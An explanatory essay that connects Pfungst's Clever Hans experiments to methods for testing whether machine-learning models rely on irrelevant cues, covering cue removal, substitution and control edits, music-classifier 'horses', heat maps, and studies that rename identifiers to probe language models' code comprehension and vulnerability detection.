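Pfungst next asked people to think of a word such as "up", "down", "left", "right", "yes" or "no", and tried to identify it. He was right in 73% of 350 trials with 12 people. They chose from four or six words each time, so guessing would have been right roughly 17–25% of the time. He could identify the words from slight movements of the head and eyes. People who learned about these movements found it very hard to stop making them.

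Pfungst could also create new signals of this kind. He asked people to think of one of four German words, among them "Ibis" and "Kürbis" (pumpkin), and answered each word with a different arm movement. People don't naturally make a particular head movement when they think of these words, but after a few trials two of his subjects began to make small ones that matched his arm movements. He then guessed the word correctly in all 35 trials. The subjects thought the arm movements were irrelevant. Pfungst suspected that he and Schillings had picked up the signal for "no" in a similar way, by watching Hans shake his head for von Osten.

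These experiments show that people give such signals without knowing it, and that an attentive observer can use them. They can't show that Hans used them, so Pfungst also needed the deliberate signals in the courtyard.

### The movement on paper

So far, the evidence for the jerk had depended on people seeing it. To record it, Pfungst adapted a device that the psychiatrist Robert Sommer had built to measure trembling hands. Three levers rested against the subject's head, one for each direction of movement, and scratched lines on smoked paper wrapped around a turning drum. The device could register movements as small as a tenth of a millimetre. Another lever traced the subject's breathing, and markers recorded the time and Pfungst's taps.

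The jerk showed up in the line for up-and-down movement. In forty recordings from four people, it averaged 1 millimetre and ranged from 0.1 to 2.3 millimetres. It nearly always coincided with the first deep breath after the wait, but it also appeared when people held their breath, so breathing in didn't cause it. Pfungst stopped tapping 0.3 seconds after the jerk on average, the same reaction time he had estimated for Hans.

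Von Osten never sat in the device, so Pfungst compared the recordings with what he remembered of von Osten's movements and estimated that those movements were at most a fifth of a millimetre. This figure is less certain than the others. Pfungst could make deliberate jerks nearly as small as his own involuntary ones, but not reliably, and he sometimes made a larger one. The deliberate signals therefore prove only that Hans responded to jerks of about Pfungst's size. The inference that Hans also responded to von Osten's much smaller jerks is well supported, because he failed with von Osten, as with everyone else, when he couldn't see the questioner or the questioner didn't know the answer.

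Movements this small make it hard to rule out cues by watching for them. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that too many animal studies still got through peer review without proper controls for cueing. As a precaution in the experiments for *Effect of horse sleep behavior on performance* (2026), an experienced animal trainer watched the other experimenters while they tested the first 6 of 16 horses, and reminded them about their posture and gaze. A trainer may well catch someone leaning towards the correct object, but the circus manager on the 1904 commission was also an expert, and he missed the head jerk.

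Two of the four people in the recordings, Schillings and a student named von Manteuffel, knew roughly which movement Pfungst was looking for. They were afraid of spoiling the results and became tense, and their head jerks shrank. Pfungst's success in reading von Manteuffel's numbers fell from 73% to 20%, and Schillings's from at least 75% to 23%. The other two, both students, didn't know what he was looking for and jerked their heads as before.

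## Turning the horse tests into tests of a trained model

In 2014 Bob Sturm, who studies software that analyses music, adapted Pfungst's tests to machine learning. The tests suit a trained model because they need only its answers, so the tester doesn't have to understand what happens inside it.

The tester first writes down the feature the model should use, such as a missing bounds check, and the cue it may be using instead, such as the word "bad" in a function's name. Next the tester edits the cue in every test item without changing the correct answer. The model answers both versions, and the tester compares the answers item by item.

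In the blinder trials, Pfungst had the questioner ask for each number first out of sight and then in view. Hans might in principle have benefited from hearing the question twice, but a model that answers each version of a question in a fresh session can't, because it keeps no memory of the other version.

### Removal, substitution and control

The table compares three kinds of edit. The code examples use the flawed C function `copy_bad`, so the correct verdict is "vulnerable" throughout.

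| Edit | With Hans | With a code model | What a solver that uses only this cue does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Large blinders hide the questioner | Rename `copy_bad` to `f1` | Can no longer answer reliably |
| Substitution | Pfungst asks for 13 but stays bent until the twentieth tap | Rename `copy_bad` to `copy_good` | Gives the answer that the new cue points to |
| Control | Hans wears the same blinders but can see the questioner | Rename `src` and `n` but keep `copy_bad` | Answers as before |

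A control edit changes about as much of the item as the other edits do, but leaves the suspected cue alone. Testers need one because a model can change its answer for reasons unrelated to the cue. In an extreme case, Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, made a neural network assign any label they liked to the same piece of music, with high confidence, by altering the input very slightly. In one example, the alteration had roughly one five-hundredth of the power of the original signal. The changed labels showed that the network was fragile, but they didn't identify any particular property of the music as its cue.

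Kereliuk and colleagues used the network's parameters to find alterations that would fool it, and someone who renames a few variables is much less likely to find such an alteration by accident. But without a control, the tester can't tell how many outputs any edit of that size would have flipped.

Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon (2019) describe a similar procedure in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions*. They warn that if the tester makes the same edit to the training data and the test data, the cue may survive in a new form. Suppose someone replaces "bad" with `var0` and "good" with `var1` throughout a collection of programs. The new names mean nothing to a human reader, but a model trained on the edited programs can learn that `var0` goes with a flaw. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues therefore prefer to edit only the training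 data or only the test data.

They also compare removing two suspected cues separately with removing both together. Suppose that deleting the comments lowers a model's accuracy by 2 percentage points, renaming the functions lowers it by 3, and doing both lowers it by 20. The model could rely on either cue when the other was removed, so someone who had tried only the separate edits would wrongly conclude that neither mattered much.

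### Measuring the change

For each item, let y be the correct answer, a the model's answer before the edit, and b its answer after it. In a substitution test, let z be the answer that the new cue points to, which must differ from y.

- *Accuracy change* is the share of items with b = y, minus the share with a = y.
- *Flip rate* is the share of items with a ≠ b.
- *Share moving toward the cue* is, among the items with a ≠ z, the share with b = z.

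The share of answers that move toward the cue is most informative when there are many possible wrong answers. Hans could tap almost any number, but a model asked whether code is vulnerable can give only one wrong answer. Every newly wrong answer then counts as moving toward the cue, even if the edit merely confused the model. To address this, the tester can check how many answers move the same way after a control edit, or ask a question with more possible answers, such as which type of weakness the code has.

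Accuracy change can hide much of what happened. Suppose a model judges 200 programs as vulnerable or not, and gets 170 right before renaming and 150 right afterwards. These are invented numbers, and the totals alone would fit many different patterns of answers. Here is one of them:

| | Right after renaming | Wrong after renaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before renaming | 140 | 30 | 170 |
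| Wrong before renaming | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The model lost 30 correct answers and gained 10. Its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, from 85% to 75%, but its verdict changed on 40 programs, a flip rate of 20%. With only two possible verdicts, every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. With more than two, the model could also have switched from one wrong answer to another on some of the 20 programs it got wrong both times.

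McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results of this kind, shows whether the fall in accuracy could be down to chance. It ignores the 160 programs on which nothing changed. If renaming were as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one, the 40 flips should split about evenly, 20 each way. The test statistic measures how far they depart from that:

(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 10 or more about 0.2% of the time, so the fall in accuracy is unlikely to be luck. Comparing answers item by item also makes the test more sensitive here. Using only the totals, as if they came from two unrelated sets of 200 programs, would have given an equivalent statistic of 6.25.

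McNemar's test doesn't measure the flip rate, though. If the model had lost 20 answers and gained 20, the statistic would be zero, even though renaming had changed 40 verdicts. To judge how many flips the telling names caused, the tester needs the control edit. The names probably caused few of them if the control edit also flips 36 verdicts, and many of them if it flips only four. Many language models' output is also partly random, so the tester should give the model the unedited programs twice to see how many verdicts change without an edit.

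Sturm and Flexer warn in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) that every statistical test makes strong assumptions. McNemar's test assumes that the items are independent, but 200 programs written from a handful of templates are not. A small p-value also applies only to the comparison that the experimenter ran. When Sturm and Flexer randomly split a music collection into training and test recordings, the best classifier of one type beat the best of another. When they repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits, the first type won only about three times in five.

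### Sturm's "horses"

Music classifiers were scoring about as well as people on standard collections, and many researchers took this as evidence that the software had learned something about music. In *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (2014), Sturm tested that inference on three leading systems, using two experiments modelled on the tests of Clever Hans. He concluded that all three got excellent scores without using musical knowledge.

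Sturm called such a system a "horse", meaning one that seems capable of a remarkable human feat but relies on irrelevant characteristics. He didn't intend the term as an insult, as he explained in *On horses in MIR* (2014), a message to other researchers in the field. A "horse" can still be useful if the characteristic it relies on is also present when people use the system.

Sturm's blog post *How music listening programs can be easily fooled* describes a system that sorted recordings into seven rhythms with 88% accuracy. In that collection, each rhythm tended to have a particular tempo. When Sturm slightly changed the tempo of the test recordings, the system did no better than chance. With a similar procedure, he got another system to put the same classical and country pieces into various other genres, though the edited versions sounded much like the originals.

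Sturm compared the tempo changes to blindfolding Hans. They were arguably more like a mistimed jerk of the questioner's head, because a recording played slightly faster still has a tempo, which may now match a different dance.

Another test, which Sturm had first run in 2012, used random computer-generated music instead of altered recordings. A genre classifier with 82% accuracy picked out the pieces it rated as perfect examples of disco, blues and so on. Sturm kept ten for each of the ten genres and played them to people, who couldn't recognise any of the genres. So the classifier gave high ratings to pieces that lacked whatever makes a genre recognisable to a listener, but the test didn't show what it was responding to instead.

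The word "horse" caught on enough for Queen Mary University of London to hold a workshop about it. The announcement, *HORSE 2016* (2016), asked researchers whether they had found a "horse" in their own field.

### Dissecting a dance-music classifier

In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) analysed a neural network that sorted ballroom music into cha cha, jive, quickstep, rumba, samba, tango and waltz. After training on 492 recordings, it classified 190 of another 206 correctly. The recordings came from a collection built to test whether software could recognise repeated rhythmic patterns, so those patterns were the intended feature.

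Before changing any recordings, Sturm worked out which cues the network could have used. The software that prepared the recordings for the network kept timing but discarded most information about instruments, melody and harmony. Instruments would otherwise have been enough to identify some dances, since the bandoneon, a kind of concertina, appeared only in tangos. Tempo was an obvious candidate because competition rules set a range for each dance, such as 120–128 beats per minute for cha cha and 168–176 for jive.

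A simple program given only the tempo of each recording also did well. It roughly matched the neural network once Sturm had doubled or halved the tempos of certain dances, although making that adjustment requires already knowing the dance. This showed that tempo carried much of the information needed to pick the right label, but not that the network used it.

Sturm then took each recording that the network had labelled correctly and changed its tempo 1% at a time, without altering the pitch, until the label changed. Changes of about 5% reduced accuracy to chance, which is one in seven. A change of that size makes a 30-second recording only 1.5 seconds longer or shorter. For the cha cha recordings, an average increase of 3.7 beats per minute was enough to change the label, and the network then called most of them tangos.

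Sturm searched for a change that would break each correct answer, which makes any system look worse, so his result doesn't show that speeding up every recording by 5% would reduce the network to guessing. In a later test, he stretched every recording by 32 different amounts, up to 15% either way. The network's accuracy fell a lot but stayed well above chance. It still recognised 66% of the altered waltzes and about 47% of the altered cha chas.

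The control edit is more reassuring, because Sturm used the same search for it. He shifted the pitch without altering the tempo, and even shifts of 16% had little effect. He made both edits with the same audio software, so damage from processing the sound probably didn't cause the failures. But the network received hardly any information about pitch, so it could have ignored pitch shifts and still been fragile to any change in timing.

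Substitution is a better test of whether the network was merely fragile, because a fragile network's wrong answers should have been scattered. Instead, they often went to one particular dance. When Sturm set every cha cha, jive and tango recording to between 129 and 130.5 beats per minute, the network labelled all of them tango. At 95 to 96.5, it labelled every cha cha, rumba and tango recording a rumba. By choosing the tempo, Sturm could make the network label all the cha chas as rumbas, sambas, tangos or waltzes. Pfungst did something similar when he controlled the number of taps by how long he stayed bent.

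Changing the tempo didn't give Sturm complete control over the network's labels. He had predicted that he could get any label for any recording, but he found no tempo at which the network gave all 206 the same label. Some of the results also fit poorly with tempo alone. The network called every cha cha and rumba a waltz at about 140 to 144 beats per minute, though competition waltzes run at 84 to 90 and Viennese waltzes at 174 to 180. Sturm therefore described the cue as something closely related to tempo.

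He also gave the network a beat and almost nothing else, much as Pfungst had stooped in front of Hans without asking a question. He made 200 recordings of a repeated burst of noise, at rates from 50 to 260 bursts a minute. They all had the same trivial rhythm, but the network assigned them to different dances with high confidence, depending on the rate. When he made every third burst louder, which should suggest a waltz, the network showed no strong tendency to classify the recordings as waltzes.

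Whether a network should use tempo to tell dances apart depends on its task. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues accept tempo as a cue for software that identifies dance styles, because the speed of the music limits which steps people can do. They don't accept it for software that identifies rhythmic patterns, because a pattern stays the same when a band plays a little faster. The same network can therefore be right for the right reason on only one of these tasks, so the tester has to name the intended feature before looking at the results. Sturm similarly argues that calling tempo the real task of his network would mean changing the criterion for success after the test.

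### Filtering out sound that nobody can hear

That objection doesn't apply to sound below 20 hertz, which people can't hear. Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar tested several classifiers on a popular collection of 1,000 half-minute music excerpts from ten genres (*Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, 2016). They filtered the very low frequencies out of the test recordings and checked that they couldn't hear the difference themselves. One classifier's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 31.6%. Others, which used more elaborate descriptions of the sound, lost less; one fell from 85.6% to 64.8%.

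A second experiment tested whether a simple classifier could identify genres from the inaudible sound alone. The classifier, a decision tree that applies a series of yes-or-no rules, got 60.4% of the genres right. Guessing would have got 10%.

The collection also contained duplicate recordings and several pieces by the same artists, so a random split could put near-copies in both the training set and the test set. When the researchers removed the faulty recordings and kept each artist's work in only one of the two sets, the decision tree's accuracy dropped to 22.5%. Much of the information in the inaudible sound may therefore have been about particular artists or recordings, and only indirectly about their genres.

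In this cleaner test, filtering still cut the first classifier's accuracy from 55.0% to 22.4%, a surprisingly large fall if the inaudible sound held so little information about genre. The decision tree may have been bad at using that information. Or the filter may have made the classifier fail by giving it inputs unlike any in its training data, much as uncomfortable blinders might make a horse fail. A control filter that altered another uninformative part of the signal by a similar amount would help distinguish the two explanations.

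### Heat maps and the source tag

Sturm could guess that tempo was the cue because he knew dance music well and had studied how the software worked. Testers don't always know which cue to suspect. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used heat maps to look for cues. These maps colour the parts of an image according to how much they contributed to a model's output.

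Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the model's score for an answer such as "horse" and works backwards through the layers, dividing the score among the parts of each layer that fed into it. Every pixel ends up with a share, and the shares add up to the original score.

The researchers compared two image classifiers on 9,963 photographs: a neural network and a classifier that used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both were very accurate on horses. The neural network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, but for some pictures the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the bottom left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of horse pictures. Nobody seems to have noticed this before, since people rarely look through a collection that large.

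The researchers then cut the tag out of horse pictures. This greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" prediction but hardly affected the neural network's, so it is unlikely that the cut had simply ruined the pictures. They also tried substitution by adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, which changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

Most of the horse pictures had no tag, so the tag can't explain every correct answer. The researchers had a computer sort the heat maps into groups and found that the classifier recognised some horse pictures by the horse and rider, and others by wooden hurdles and similar surroundings. In two more groups, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones, it relied on the tag.

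Tempo and the source tag are also different kinds of cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that arise when people collect data. Dancers prefer certain tempos, so a classifier that relies on tempo may keep working on new recordings. The source tag is correlated with horses only because of how the photographs were collected, so it will be useless for photographs from elsewhere.

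Like watching von Osten's head, looking at a heat map can suggest a cue that nobody had thought of, but it doesn't show what the model would have answered without that cue. For example, suppose a classifier answers "horse" if it detects either a tag or a horse. For a picture with both, a heat map might give each half the credit, even though removing either one alone would leave the answer unchanged. Editing the picture would reveal this, whereas the heat map only divides up the score for the original picture.

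A heat map also shows where the model's evidence lies, but not which feature there matters. If a map of `copy_bad` highlighted the line with `memcpy`, the model might be responding to the unchecked copy or to the comment "FLAW" on the same line. Deleting only the comment would help to distinguish the two.

People can misread the maps too. The neural network had looked sound on horses, and the researchers had inspected its heat maps for all 20 categories in the collection by eye without noticing a problem. Only the automatic sorting revealed that the network was using the borders of the images to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had filled in the borders of other pictures, mostly with plain blue for aeroplanes. When they changed the filling, the network's output changed considerably.

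## Replacing names with neutral placeholders

Neutral renaming is a form of cue removal that replaces the names in a program with placeholders such as `var0`, which give no hint of what the code does.

### Renaming without breaking the program

An ordinary search-and-replace would break most programs. In `copy_bad`, replacing every "n" with `var1` would turn the keyword `const` into `covar1st`. A renaming tool therefore first parses the program (works out its grammatical structure) to tell the parameter `n` from an "n" inside another word.

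The tool then lists the names that the program defines, such as its functions, parameters and variables, and finds every reference to each one. It can't rely on spelling alone, because two functions may have unrelated variables that are both called `n`. The tool replaces each name with a placeholder in its definition and everywhere it is used, including calls from other files.

A placeholder must not clash with a name already in use. Suppose a function reads a program-wide setting called `var2`, and the tool renames one of the function's own variables to `var2`. The program may still compile, but the function now reads its own variable instead of the setting.

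After renaming, `copy_bad` looks like this:

```c
void func0(const char *var0, size_t var1)
{
    char var2[16];
    memcpy(var2, var0, var1);   /* FLAW */
}
```

The comment is still there, so a tester who wants to remove every label has to delete it separately.

The last step is to check that the program still does the same thing. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, checked that each program's parsed structure was the same before and after the edit, apart from the renamed words. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, ran each renamed function on its original input and compared the outputs.

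To check that renaming kept the flaw in `copy_bad`, a tester can run the original and renamed versions under a tool that detects memory errors and confirm that it reports the same overflow in each. Comparing their outputs isn't enough, because a repaired function would behave the same as the flawed one when n is 16 or less, and C doesn't define what happens when n is larger.

These checks are harder on real software, where a flaw may depend on a long chain of function calls and on how the project is built. Lu and colleagues therefore applied their 26 kinds of edit, including renaming, only to the self-contained Juliet programs, which they could compile automatically and check by hand. Two of the researchers also marked the lines that caused each flaw and kept them unchanged. This preserves the flaw but can also prevent names from being replaced. Locking the `memcpy` line in `copy_bad`, for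 example, would keep `buf`, `src` and `n` unchanged and leave only the function's own name free to change.

### Names that have to stay

`memcpy` and `size_t` kept their names in `func0` because C's standard library defines them. Names that a program looks up while running are also risky to change. The Python web framework Django, for example, creates some methods by inserting a data field's name into the pattern `get_%s_display`. A tool that renames a call to `get_status_display` but doesn't recognise the pattern will leave the program calling a method that doesn't exist.

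Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, avoided this problem by leaving the real project's names unchanged and putting a translator between the project and the model. The translator replaces the project's own names in everything the model reads and restores them in the commands the model sends back. It doesn't replace Python's keywords and built-in functions or the names of outside libraries.

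Names that aren't replaced can still reveal the answer. Careless use of `memcpy` is a well-known source of buffer overflows, so a model might answer "vulnerable" whenever `memcpy` appears. It would be right about `func0` without looking for a bounds check. Adding the repaired version of `func0` to the test exposes this shortcut, because it also calls `memcpy`.

Shen and colleagues estimated how much such outside names help models decide whether a description matches a piece of code. They added a line of code giving each outside function or variable a new local name, then used the new name everywhere else. In C, this would be like storing the address of `memcpy` in a pointer called `func1` and calling `func1` instead.

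The added line could itself confuse a model, so the fair comparison is with neutrally renamed programs that contained a similar but useless addition. Moving the outside names lowered the scores of GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and GPT-4o-mini by a further 2 to 4 percentage points. The useless addition alone lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's score by about 15 points, so without this control the effect of moving the names would have looked far larger for that model.

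### Summaries and outputs

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on summarising programs and on predicting their output. The programs came from ClassEval, a collection of Python classes with descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench, which contains solutions to programming-contest problems. For output prediction, the researchers compared four renaming schemes:

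- neutral placeholders such as `class1`, `method1` and `var1`
- look-alike names, made of long runs of characters that are hard to tell apart
- terms from an unrelated field, such as the medical `adrenaline_fd`
- misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up

GPT-4o graded the summaries against reference summaries, on a scale converted to 0–100. After renaming, the score for its own summaries of ClassEval classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7. The other three models' scores fell by between 11 and 20 points. In one example, GPT-4o's summary of the original code identified it as a Minesweeper game, but its summary of the renamed code described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned the game.

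Scores for summaries of the contest programs barely changed. The largest loss was 5.6 points, and Llama 4 Maverick gained slightly. Replacing the names removed little information because variable names in these programs were typically about two characters long, compared with about eight in ClassEval.

The fall on ClassEval is unsurprising, because a summary should explain what code is for, and a name like `MinesweeperGame` may be the only place where the programmer wrote that down. A summary that correctly described the grid updates but didn't mention Minesweeper would still lose marks.

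Output prediction is a better test of whether a model follows the code. A function that adds up 1, 2 and 3 returns 6 whether its name is `total` or `func0`, so a reader who traced every step correctly would be just as accurate after the names changed. Yet Le and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench.

The paper doesn't say which model or renaming scheme those figures belong to, and they don't match any single model or the four-model average in its more detailed results. The table below gives some of those detailed results, which cover 37 ClassEval programs and 96 LiveCodeBench programs chosen for their complicated branching. Each figure is the percentage of outputs predicted correctly at the first attempt, averaged over five runs.

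| Model | ClassEval, original | Neutral | Look-alike | LiveCodeBench, original | Neutral | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 |

Neutral placeholders lowered the four models' scores by an average of about 4 points on ClassEval and 7 on LiveCodeBench, less than the headline figures suggest. The ClassEval results are also imprecise because each of the 37 programs is worth 2.7 points. GPT-4o's loss of 6.4 points amounts to two or three programs, and Llama 4 Maverick's gain amounts to less than one. Llama's loss of 14.9 points on LiveCodeBench, about 14 programs, is harder to dismiss.

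Look-alike names caused a larger drop, averaging about 9 points on ClassEval and 14 on LiveCodeBench. They convey at least as much about the program as `var1` does but are much easier to confuse, so the extra loss probably comes from mixing up variables. Neutral placeholders may cause some of the same trouble, since `var7` and `var8` are easier to confuse than `width` and `height`.

### Do names help a model remember?

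Le and colleagues offer another explanation. A model may have seen a benchmark program and its output in training, and familiar names may help it recall that output instead of working it out.

To test this, they needed questions for which recall and calculation would give different answers. They had GPT-4o write new inputs for the programs and kept only those that produced a different output from the published one. They also dropped programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a wrong guess could easily match the old answer. A model that repeats the old output for a new input has probably remembered it.

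With the original names, GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 LiveCodeBench samples and Llama 4 Maverick did so for nine. Look-alike names reduced both counts to five, and misleading names reduced them to two for GPT-4o and three for Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek V3 never gave the old output for a LiveCodeBench sample.

This is good evidence that some models sometimes recall answers and that familiar names make recall more likely, but weaker evidence that lost recall explains the fall in accuracy. DeepSeek V3 lost 7.5 points on LiveCodeBench with look-alike names, although it showed no sign of recall there. On ClassEval, where accuracy also fell, GPT-4o repeated one old output, DeepSeek V3 repeated two, and Llama 4 Maverick repeated none.

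The recall check also left out neutral placeholders. Accuracy with placeholders does fit the recall explanation on LiveCodeBench, where DeepSeek V3 lost only 0.7 points, compared with 7.4 for GPT-4o and 14.9 for Llama 4 Maverick, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

In some other experiments, removing names made almost no difference. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, tested seven small models on 20 functions of fewer than 15 lines, before and after replacing meaningful names with uninformative ones. Only two models had scored high enough on the original code for a large drop to be possible. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy went from 63.8% to 64.2%, and SmolLM3-3B's from 45.0% to 44.0%. In an earlier study, 50 computer science students scored 40.5% on the same functions with the original names and 38.7% without them. The functions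 came from a public benchmark, so the models could have seen them before. But the functions were also short, which makes it easier to keep track of the variables.

Shen and colleagues found something similar when they asked models for the type of a variable, such as a number or a piece of text. They picked 317 variables whose type was clear from the surrounding code and replaced only that variable's name with a placeholder. GPT-3.5-turbo lost 2.2 points, GPT-4o-mini lost 3.1 and Llama 3.1 70B lost none. None of these changes was statistically significant. They found much larger losses when models had to match code to a description. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, fell from 88.3% to 79.7%. Names seem to matter less when a few nearby lines are enough to determine the answer.

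### Newer models

The 2026 experiments on more recent models replaced names with real but unrelated words, so their results may not apply exactly to placeholders like `var0`.

Spiess and colleagues asked 14 models to predict the output of short Python functions from the CRUXEval benchmark. They replaced every name with one drawn at random from popular Python projects, favouring common names. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5 Nano's fell from 97.2% to 93.9%. The 11 open models, all much smaller, lost between 1 and 7 percentage points.

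GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 75.8% when the researchers replaced names with neutral placeholders. This drop doesn't by itself show that the model depended heavily on names, because other changes lowered accuracy almost as much. It fell to 79.6% when the researchers kept the names and changed the inputs, and to 76.2% when they kept both the programs and the inputs and only added instructions about data types and errors to the prompt.

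Renaming was therefore one of several changes that had much the same effect on GPT-5.2. The model may have memorised some of the benchmark in its original form, which would explain why its accuracy ended up in the same range whatever the researchers changed. Spiess and colleagues didn't establish this. They found that the new prompt made GPT-5.2 wrongly predict an error in about 4% of cases, but couldn't explain the rest of its mistakes.

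Chen and colleagues tested whether models could repair bugs in whole projects, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model searches the project, edits the code and runs commands, and it succeeds if its repair passes the project's tests. The translator replaced parts of names consistently. If "Query" became "Ledger" and "Set" became "Suite", `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`, and other names containing "Query" changed to match.

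The table shows the percentage of bugs repaired. The last column combines the three edits with a reworded bug report.

| Model | Original | Names replaced | Definitions reordered | Code rewritten | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |

Replacing names lowered each model's score by 6 to 7.4 points, more than any other single edit. The other edits aren't quite fair controls, though, because the reordering and rewriting applied only to code connected with the correct repair, while the renaming covered the whole project.

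With the names replaced, GPT-5.4-mini also took 33% more actions per bug, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash took 112% more. When Chen and colleagues applied all the edits together, both models spent over 80% of their extra actions exploring the project. In one Django example, the number of actions rose from 37 to 217, but the model made the same repair. Names help a reader find the right file in a large project, so losing them could explain much of the increase even if the model had memorized nothing.

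There is also evidence that the models had memorized parts of these projects. The researchers gave them bug reports piece by piece, with no access to the code. For over 65% of the bugs, each model produced details it hadn't yet been given, such as the name of the affected file or the logic of the fix.

Chen and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 bug-repair tasks created after its release, which it was unlikely to have seen in training. It solved 17.3% of them with or without the edits. This suggests that the edits hadn't simply made every task harder, which supports the recall explanation. But 17.3% is only 19 tasks. If the model had lost the same proportion of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, a drop small enough that chance variation could have offset it. The test also applied all the edits together, so it can't isolate the effect of replacing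 names.

Stronger models than these have come out since, and the size of the losses may already be out of date.

### Vulnerability detectors

Researchers were changing names in code to test vulnerability detectors before today's large chat models took over the task. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) tested six smaller models trained to detect vulnerabilities, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder. They edited the code in 11 ways, such as renaming a function or replacing its parameter names with random ones. They had first removed telltale words, such as "bad" in a comment above a vulnerable function, from one of their two main datasets.

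The edits lowered accuracy by an average of 2.5 percentage points on one dataset and the F1 score by 0.043 on the other. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flaws a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Training the detectors on programs edited in the same way recovered about two thirds of the loss, but training them on programs edited in a different way didn't help.

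A detector can keep most of its score after renaming and still not be responding to the flaw. Risse and Böhme showed this with another test, in which they paired vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. After ordinary training, none of the six detectors could tell the two versions apart, and the detectors' average accuracy was worse than guessing.

General-purpose language models also perform only slightly worse on average when names are replaced. In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025) renamed the variables, methods and classes in the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of more than 2,000 Java test programs, and reported results for ten models. GPT-5's F1 score fell from 0.87 to 0.84, o3-mini's stayed at 0.86 and GPT-5-mini's rose from 0.83 to 0.84. GPT-4o's fell from 0.74 to 0.69. Deepcoder, a 14-billion-parameter model,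 had the largest drop, from 0.72 to 0.66.

Such averages can hide many changed answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*. They found that disguising code barely changed the total number of flaws the models detected, although individual answers flipped in both directions. Renaming was one of the weaker disguises.

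After renaming, GPT-4o scored 0.69, only slightly better than the 0.68 or so that a model would get by calling every program vulnerable, since about half of the OWASP programs are. It caught 99% of the vulnerable programs, but only 53% of its alarms were correct. GPT-5 and o3-mini still scored well above 0.68, so they must have been using something other than the names that Johnson and colleagues changed, possibly the flaws themselves, or library names and other clues still in the code.

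## Giving a program the names of another program

Accuracy can drop after neutral renaming for reasons other than reliance on a cue. A tester can check whether a model follows the names by replacing them with names from a different program. If it does, it should give the answer that fits the other program. Similarly, Hans tapped 20 when Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until the twentieth tap.

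### What a lower score leaves open

Spiess and colleagues replaced the names in short Python functions with unrelated ones. In a separate test, they kept the names and rearranged the code, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops and inserting lines that never run. GPT-5.2's accuracy at predicting outputs fell to 76.4% after the rearranging, almost exactly as far as it fell after renaming. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro lost more accuracy from rearranging than from renaming, so a drop after renaming may reflect a general sensitivity to edits.

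Image recognition researchers have the same problem. When they delete the parts of a picture that seem important and a network's accuracy falls, the network may have needed those parts, or it may not have been trained on pictures with holes in them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes retraining the network on the altered pictures. With 90% of the input removed, a retrained network still scored 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact pictures, so much of the accuracy lost without retraining may be due to the unfamiliar holes. But retraining produces a different network, and its score can't show what the original one was using.

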